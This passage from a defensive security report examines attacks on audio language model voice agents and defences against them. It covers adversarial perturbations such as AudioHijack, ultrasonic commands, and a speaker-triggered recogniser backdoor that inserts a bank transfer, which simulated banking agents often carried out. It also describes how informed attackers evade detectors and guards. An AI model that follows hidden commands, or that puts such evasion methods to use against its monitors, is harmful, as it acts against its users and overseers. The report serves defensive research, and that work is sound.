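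The table shows the AUC against Carlini and Wagner's method, first for an attacker unaware of the detector and then for one who knew exactly how it worked. In the second case, the attacker had to keep the perturbation's peak at least about 29 dB below the recording's.

| Distortion | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker | Tried on AudioHijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | yes |
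| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | yes |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | yes |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | no |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.94 | yes |

An AUC below 0.5 means the attacks looked less suspicious than ordinary speech. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding remained effective because a perturbation survives them only if it changes the broad features of the speech. Informed attackers could still defeat both, but only with audible perturbations, about 15 to 17 dB below the recording. Attacks that aimed only to cause errors were harder to detect, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.97 even when the attacker did not know about WaveGuard.

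### Why the results did not carry over

Chen and colleagues tested four distortions against AudioHijack, and all four had AUCs below 0.6, little better than guessing. They did not test mel inversion, which the WaveGuard study had recommended for products that serve the public.

The researchers also had to change what the detector compares. A recogniser should produce nearly the same transcript each time, but an audio language model can summarise one meeting in many different ways. Comparing its answers letter by letter would flag ordinary recordings too. They therefore measured the change in the model's output probabilities, as in the masking test.

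The paper offers two likely reasons for the failure: the distortions don't remove AudioHijack's echo-like changes, and the output probabilities are too unstable to use as a signal. If the attack survives the distortion, no comparison of the model's outputs for the original and distorted recordings will reveal it, but if the only problem is the unstable probabilities, a better comparison might work. For example, software could check whether the model proposes the same tool call for both recordings. Tool calls are easier to compare than free text because they have a fixed format. Nobody seems to have tested this check on AudioHijack.

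A result from Sadasivan and colleagues suggests that attacks are harder to stop in digital files. Full-strength noise reduction always stopped their computed noise after it had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded, but the noise in the original file still worked 70 percent of the time.

### Two earlier ideas

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, assumed that a perturbation fitted to a complete recording would stop working if the recording was cut short. They transcribed the first part of a clip alone and compared the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should nearly match for ordinary speech. The test had an AUC of about 0.93 against Carlini and Wagner's method, and the team reported that it withstood attackers who knew about it. According to the WaveGuard study, later researchers fooled the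 test every time with perturbations that also worked on the cut recordings.

This test would also be hard to use with an audio language model. A transcript of the first half of a recording should match the first half of the full transcript, but a summary of the first half of a meeting needn't resemble half of the full summary.

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accepted that attackers would always find some perturbation and tried to make it audible. They removed the parts of a recording that people can't hear, including quiet sounds hidden by louder ones at nearby frequencies, and retrained the Kaldi recogniser on what was left. Attackers with full knowledge of the system could still make it transcribe a chosen command, but only by adding clearly audible noise. A listening test with 355 people confirmed that these clips were easy to tell from clean ones. Very aggressive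 filtering stopped the attacks altogether but made the recogniser worse on ordinary speech.

Dompteur assumes that a person is listening and will find the noise suspicious. AudioHijack weakens both parts of that assumption, because its changes are largely in sound that people can hear but resemble room echo, and an agent working through a folder of files may have no human listener.

### Reading the agent's attention

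The best detector in the AudioHijack study looked for a shift in the model's attention from the user's request to the recording, which the attack causes. This shift is visible inside the model even when the reply looks harmless.

A language model calculates attention in many parallel units called heads, which are arranged in layers. For every head, Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention on the user's request from the attention on the audio. If a head gives the audio 0.1 and the request 0.3, the difference is −0.2, and an attack that reverses those weights changes it to +0.2. The researchers collected the differences from all heads into one list, reduced it to the few combinations that varied most between recordings, and trained a simple classifier to separate attacks from ordinary recordings with a straight boundary.

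The detector's precision was 0.98, so 98 percent of the recordings it flagged were attacks. Its recall, or true positive rate, was 0.93. It caught fewer attacks and raised a larger share of false alarms when the attacker knew about it and adapted.

An operator needs access to the model's internal calculations to run this detector. A company that runs an open model on its own servers has that access, but a developer who rents a model through an online service usually doesn't, and would depend on the provider to run it.

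It is also uncertain how well the boundary would hold in everyday use, because some honest requests, such as asking for a word-for-word transcript, presumably require much more attention to the audio than others. Research on text models has begun to examine this problem. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests whether the alarm threshold carries over to realistic agents for Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for attention moving from the user's task to injected text. It also proposes replacing the single threshold with a trained classifier. Nobody seems to have done the same for audio.

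### Ten attacks among 100,000 recordings

As with LipRead, attacks were far more common in these tests than they would probably be in a real service. The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical service that receives 100,000 recordings a day, ten of them attacks. It uses the masking detector's best equal error rate. The attention detector's false positive rate, about 1.9 percent, assumes that its test contained equal numbers of attacks and ordinary recordings.

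| Check | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 3 | 4,000 |
| Masking | 8 | 21,000 |
| Attention | 9 | 1,900 |

The attention detector's precision would fall from 98 percent to about half a percent, with no change to the detector. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about nine ordinary recordings a day, a false positive rate of 0.009 percent.

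An operator can reduce false alarms by running the check only when a recording from outside leads to a risky action, such as sending an email or downloading a file. If one in 100 ordinary recordings leads to such an action, and the attention detector's error rates stay the same, it would raise about 19 false alarms a day and catch nine attacks. Asking about 28 users a day to confirm an action seems reasonable. The masking detector would still interrupt about 210 legitimate requests a day.

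### Newer detectors and other attacks

Several detectors and defences for audio language models have appeared since mid-2025, but there seems to be no published test of them on AudioHijack's recordings. Many deal with jailbreaks. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a model's internal signals to guard against them and was tested on six models, including Voxtral-Small and Phi-4-Multimodal. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) alters the model's internal numbers while it runs rather than flagging attacks, and reports up to 99 percent robustness against perturbed jailbreaks. These methods may not transfer to AudioHijack, because a request to search the web or email a calendar is not harmful in itself. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of voice agent security, notes that such methods need access to the model's internal states, while separate guard models add delay.

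Some newer checks work outside the agent. CADV, the defence in *Piggybacking on Perception*, detected attacks with up to 96 percent accuracy and doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice. But it looks for overlapping voices, and AudioHijack doesn't add a second speaker, so CADV would probably find no second voice to separate.

In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made audio language models answer questions wrongly with sound too low for people to hear, and built a detector for that sound. The detector uses only the spread of the recording's energy across frequencies and nothing from the agent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 89.69 and 99 percent. When it flags a recording, the system asks the user to repeat the request and gives the model both versions. Average accuracy under attack rose from 28.5 to 46.1 percent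 when the second recording was clean.

That detector decides independently of the agent, but it was trained to recognise one kind of interference in a known frequency range. AudioHijack's changes follow the frequencies of the original recording, so a summary of the spectrum might not reveal them. Asking for a second recording also doesn't help with an uploaded podcast, since the user would send the same altered file again.

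### What a different listener might add

The AudioHijack tests don't show whether a separately trained model would detect the attack, because all the defenses tested depended on the hijacked model. The warning relied on that model to resist, and the self-review relied on it to judge its own words without the recording. The other detectors measured its outputs or its attention. The attention detector succeeded where the others failed, but a separate model listening to the same file couldn't use its method because it can't see the agent's attention.

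The closest evidence is still the transfer from Voxtral-Mini to Voxtral-Small, but those models share an encoder and neither was used to check for an attack. A more useful test would take recordings that had hijacked an agent and play them to a model with a different encoder and training history. It would measure how often that model's answer supported the agent's proposed action, and how often it wrongly contradicted a legitimate action.

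## Guards that read a transcript and guards that listen

Many commercial voice agents already run a second model on the user's audio, usually a speech recogniser that transcribes the conversation. Developers often apply safety checks, called guardrails or guards, to that transcript, because checking text takes little compute and they can reuse tools built for chatbots. These guards receive only the transcript. Other guards process the audio itself, which requires more compute but may reveal what the transcript omits.

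### Where OpenAI's transcript comes from

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes three designs. A chained pipeline lets a developer check the transcript before the agent responds. In the Realtime API, a single audio language model interprets the speech, chooses tools and answers aloud. GPT-Live splits the work between a voice model that holds the conversation and a backend model that reasons and uses the tools.

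Developers using OpenAI's Realtime API can turn on a transcript of the user's speech, but the agent doesn't use it. According to the *Realtime* reference, a separate recogniser writes the transcript, which may differ from the voice model's interpretation, and developers should treat it as a "rough guide". The recogniser runs in parallel with the voice model, so the transcript can arrive after the agent has started to answer.

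In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly replied that the caller had had an auto accident. A developer reports larger mismatches in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, where the transcript omitted some phrases that were in the audio and included others that were not. This is one person's report, but it fits OpenAI's own warning.

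### Which checks run on text

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the clearest account of the company's own checks. It states that a moderation model checked text transcriptions of both the user's and the model's speech, and blocked the reply if either contained harmful language. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Some of the safeguards are new and specific to voice, but the card doesn't say whether they work on text or sound. Testers also tried audio perturbations on GPT-Live, but they tested the model without its system-level safeguards, so the tests can't show whether those safeguards would catch a hidden command. The card reports no separate results for the perturbations.

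Developers who build on the Realtime API can add their own guards. In OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, these guards read the transcript of the agent's reply, by default every 100 characters. The model generates text faster than it speaks, so a guard can often cut off a forbidden sentence before the user hears it. It might catch a hijacked agent that announces it will email the user's calendar to a stranger, but it could miss one that calls the email tool without speaking first, because there would be no transcript to read.

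A developer can close this gap by attaching a guard to the tool itself. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, in a chain of several agents, input guards run only for the first agent and output guards only for the one that produces the final answer. A guard on the email tool runs whenever an agent calls that tool.

Microsoft's version of the Realtime API follows OpenAI's specification and also uses a separate transcription model, so it adds little as a comparison. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to models from many companies, handles the timing differently. In its *Realtime API Guardrails*, a guard checks the transcript of each turn before the voice model can respond. If the guard flags the transcript, the caller hears a warning; otherwise, LiteLLM triggers the model's response.

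This solves the problem of the late transcript, but the guard still checks only the text, while the voice model responds to the audio.

### Two readings of one recording

Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* that audio can stay intelligible and sound harmless to a listener while steering an audio language model towards harmful output. A separately trained recogniser may well transcribe such a clip as a person would, so a guard that reads only the transcript could approve a song's lyrics while the agent acts on a hidden command.

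Comparing the transcript with the agent's proposed action can expose the attack. The table gives four cases. The first transcript is OpenAI's example, and the rest are illustrations.

| Transcript of the user's speech | Agent's proposed action | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| "I had otoo accident" | Open a car accident claim | Allow it, since the transcript broadly supports the action |
| Song lyrics | Email the calendar to an unknown address | Hold the action and ask the user |
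| Nothing | Send a payment | Hold the action and ask the user |
| "Email my calendar to Sam" | Email the calendar to Sam | Allow it, unless the recipient or the risk calls for confirmation |

The last case looks the same whether the command came from the user or from an ultrasonic attacker.

OpenAI's products already provide most of what this comparison needs. In the Realtime API, the developer's software can get both the transcript and the tool call. With GPT-Live, a server can attach to a running conversation and receive the transcripts and a record of the tasks passed to the backend. The main difficulty is that the tool call may be ready before the transcript. The software would have to hold risky tool calls until the transcript arrives, but the agent could keep talking in the meantime.

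The Realtime API also reports when transcription fails. The software should hold any risky action when this happens or when a muting sound has left the transcript empty.

The number of false alarms from the comparison would depend on how often the two models differ on ordinary speech, and there seems to be no published rate. Many differences, such as "Otoo" for "auto", won't matter because they don't change the action the caller wants, but a wrong digit in an account number would change it.

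### Making the transcript more accurate and less independent

To avoid mismatches, OpenAI suggests that developers send the voice model a second request, outside the conversation, asking it to transcribe exactly what the user just said. In OpenAI's examples, this cost three to five times as much as the separate recogniser when the request included only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it included the whole conversation.

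This may be worth the money for an insurance company that wants accurate records, but it doesn't provide an independent transcript for security. The second request goes through the same audio encoder, so a perturbation that takes effect there would affect the transcript too. The request could still expose some attacks, because the model has a different instruction and may write down the lyrics correctly. But AudioHijack kept working across many different user requests, so an operator shouldn't count on this. An operator who wants accurate records and an independent check could pay for both transcripts and compare the agent's actions with the independent one.

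A separate recogniser may still be related to the voice model. The options in OpenAI's example include whisper-1 and gpt-4o-transcribe, and the name gpt-4o-transcribe suggests that it may be related to OpenAI's voice models. An operator who relies on the comparison should find out whether the recogniser and the voice model share an encoder.

GPT-Live needs a different comparison because the model that receives the sound doesn't choose the tools. LiveKit, which makes software for voice applications, says the backend does, and according to Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, the backend has no audio. In one of GPT-Live's two modes, the developer supplies the backend. The voice model's signal to start a task doesn't include the task's text, so OpenAI tells developers to prepare the request from the transcript and the application's records.

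If a separate recogniser writes that transcript, a perturbation that fools only the voice model might start a task but leave the backend with just harmless lyrics. That would be useful protection, though nobody seems to have tested it. If the false command does get into the transcript, the backend will act on it, and comparing the transcript with the action will show no mismatch. The system is then a pipeline again, and an independent check needs another recogniser.

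### Guards that take the sound as input

A guard that listens can use information that a transcript leaves out. OpenAI added one to GPT-4o to monitor the model's own voice, because the model had occasionally begun to imitate the user during testing. This classifier compared the outgoing audio with the approved preset voice and stopped the conversation if they differed. OpenAI reports that it caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests, and that 96 percent of its alarms in English were correct. Guarding the user's audio is harder because there is no such reference for how an unknown user, or a podcast, should sound.

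*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) presents SALMONN-Guard, an audio language model that checks incoming audio by judging speech, other sounds and text together, and SACRED-Bench, a test set of harmful requests hidden in three ways. Some clips place the request underneath or beside harmless speech, or in a conversation between several speakers. Others combine harmless speech with a non-speech sound that supplies the dangerous meaning. The rest vary the form of the spoken question, for example by asking for a yes or no, to get past filters that check only text.

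These attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time with SALMONN-Guard. Listening to the audio helps with clips that contain non-speech sounds, because an ordinary transcript leaves those sounds out. But a 20 percent success rate is still enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

SACRED-Bench's attacks consist of real speech and sounds, with no computed perturbations, so a guard can learn to recognise them much as a careful listener would. AudioHijack's recordings contain no spoken command, so the fall from 66 to 20 percent is little evidence of how SALMONN-Guard would handle them. The guard is also an audio language model, which an attacker might fool with perturbed audio, especially if it shares an encoder with the agent.

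The test also concentrates on requests that are harmful in themselves. A hidden command to a voice agent can be an ordinary request, such as forwarding an email, so to catch it the guard has to identify who gave it. The speaker check in CADV can do this when a stranger talks over the user, but not when the false instruction appears only after the user's own voice has entered the recogniser.

### A corrupted recogniser and an honest speaker

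The attack by Krčo and colleagues adds a bank transfer to one person's transcripts, although the audio has nothing hidden in it. The attacker, perhaps an insider or a supplier of ready-made models, tampers with the recogniser before the victim uses it. This installs a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors required the attacker to add a trigger sound to the recording. Here the trigger is the victim's normal voice, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's audio once the model is in use.

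This is possible because recognisers retain information that isn't needed for the transcript. Krčo and colleagues used a simple classifier on the output of Whisper's encoder to identify the target speaker with about 98 percent accuracy. The tampering first makes the speaker's identity more prominent inside the model and then links one person's voice to the attacker's text.

The researchers chose the actor Judi Dench as their target and tested the corrupted models on 190 real clips of her speech that they hadn't used in training. They then gave up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run to agents in a simulated bank. The table shows how often the false instruction appeared and, when it did, how often each agent made the transfer.

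| Corrupted model | Instruction added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 47.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 48.9% | 76.0% |

The study's abstract gives different figures, 96.9 and up to 87.5 percent, which may come from different runs. All the percentages in the table are averages over three training runs, and some vary widely between runs. GPT-4o's 57.3 percent, for example, has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. Multiplying the insertion and execution rates for Whisper-medium suggests that between 45 and 77 percent of Dench's clips would have led to a transfer, depending on the agent.

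The attack was also fairly selective. Whisper-medium added the instruction to 1.7 percent of clips from other speakers, so most people who tried the model would notice nothing. In a simpler version of the attack, some people with similar voices triggered it more often.

A guard that listens would have little to detect, because the audio contains no second voice and no perturbation. A check that the speaker is really the customer would correctly pass. A guard that reads the corrupted transcript is misled by the same error.

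### What a clean recogniser would show

The study didn't test a second recogniser, so we can only infer how well one would work against this attack. The audio contains no request for a transfer, so a recogniser without the backdoor shouldn't write one. Its transcript would probably match the customer's words, with ordinary mistakes, and the extra instruction in the backdoored transcript would stand out. In the ultrasonic case, by contrast, every good recogniser writes down the false command.

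Even so, the method of comparison matters, because the similarity score in MVP-EARS is higher for transcripts that begin alike, and these two begin with the same sentence. If the customer's words and the false instruction are 60 characters each, the score is still 0.90, above all the cut-offs that Zeng and colleagues used. Checking whether the clean transcript justifies a $5,000 transfer would work much better.

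Small changes are harder to catch. In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a "not". It did so correctly in 35 percent of the clips where such a change was possible. They used a larger version of Whisper as the reference, and by the same measure the untampered Whisper-medium also appeared to make the change in 3.4 percent of her clips. A guard that flagged every disputed "not" could therefore raise a noticeable number of false alarms, although a disagreement about "don't send the money" would justify asking for confirmation.

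The second recogniser must not carry the same backdoor, so an operator shouldn't get both from one untrusted supplier. Even a fine-tuned copy of the first recogniser might be good enough. The researchers trained the corrupted models further on clean speech and measured how much of the backdoor survived. For this test they used a simpler version of the backdoor, which replaces everything the target says with "I am hacked", and two other actors as targets.

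| Model and target | Before | After parliamentary speech | After interviews without the target | After interviews with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Fine-tuning Whisper on clean recordings almost eliminated the backdoor, even when the recordings had nothing to do with the target. Perturbations, by contrast, often still work on a fine-tuned copy. In Qwen, an audio language model, much of the backdoor could survive unless the training included the victim's voice, and an operator who doesn't know about the attack can't know whose voice to include. The test doesn't show that fine-tuning removes the bank-transfer version. Two targets are also too few to explain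 why Watts's backdoor lasted longer than Patel's.

Disguising the customer's voice before transcription is less reliable. One method that alters the character of a voice cut the backdoor's success rate on Whisper-medium to 7.3 percent for Patel and 3.4 percent for Watts. When the researchers included disguised recordings in the tampering, the rates rose to 74.0 and 99.1 percent. An attacker can prepare for a known disguise, but would have to tamper separately with a recogniser from another source.

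### Asking the user on a screen

Comparing transcripts can't catch a command that both recognisers transcribe, and a guard that listens can miss one it hasn't been exposed to before. A confirmation that doesn't pass through the microphone works in both cases. With OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the application then shows the request on a screen and doesn't run the tool while it waits for the user to accept or reject it. OpenAI distinguishes this kind of review, in which a person or policy decides on a sensitive action, from automatic guards.

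A user who sees a $5,000 payment to a stranger on the screen knows they didn't ask for it, whether it came from an ultrasonic command, a perturbed podcast or a corrupted recogniser. Ordinary software should fill in the exact recipient and amount directly from the tool call, because a hijacked agent writing its own summary could describe the payment as something else.

A spoken "yes" is much weaker because it uses the channel under attack. An ultrasonic attacker could supply the answer as well as the command. A corrupted recogniser might also turn the customer's "don't send it" into "do send it". The experiment with negations suggests this risk, though the researchers didn't test it on confirmations. Sugawara and colleagues' randomised question has the same weakness, since the answer would still pass through the corrupted recogniser.

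Screen prompts fail when people stop reading them. Someone who sends three emails or payments a day by voice would see over 1,000 prompts a year, nearly all for things they had asked for, and might start approving them without looking. A changed amount or a recipient with a familiar name would be especially easy to miss. For tools that run in the developer's own software, OpenAI's toolkit also lets an application keep a tool approved for the rest of the session once the user has approved it. A hidden command could then trigger that tool without another prompt. Developers should probably turn this off for payments.

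Prompts also make voice agents less useful. A driver shouldn't have to look at a phone, a blind user needs an accessible prompt, and a smart speaker without a screen has to send the prompt to another device. An agent working overnight has to stop until morning. OpenAI's toolkit can save a paused task and resume it later, but the user still has to wait.

An operator can reduce the number of confirmation prompts by asking only when a payment or email is going to a new recipient. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and one in 50 leads to a payment or an outgoing email. Confirming all of these means 2,000 prompts a day. If one in ten goes to a recipient the user has never dealt with, confirming only those means 200. An attacker who wants money or private data usually needs it sent somewhere new, so these prompts would still cover most such attacks. They wouldn't cover commands to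 unlock a door or delete files, which need a separate rule.

Asking the user only when the action doesn't match the transcript would further reduce the number of prompts. That may be a reasonable compromise for a calendar change, which the user can easily undo. For a large payment, it would bring back the weakness that the screen was meant to remove, because an ultrasonic command produces no mismatch and so would never trigger the prompt.
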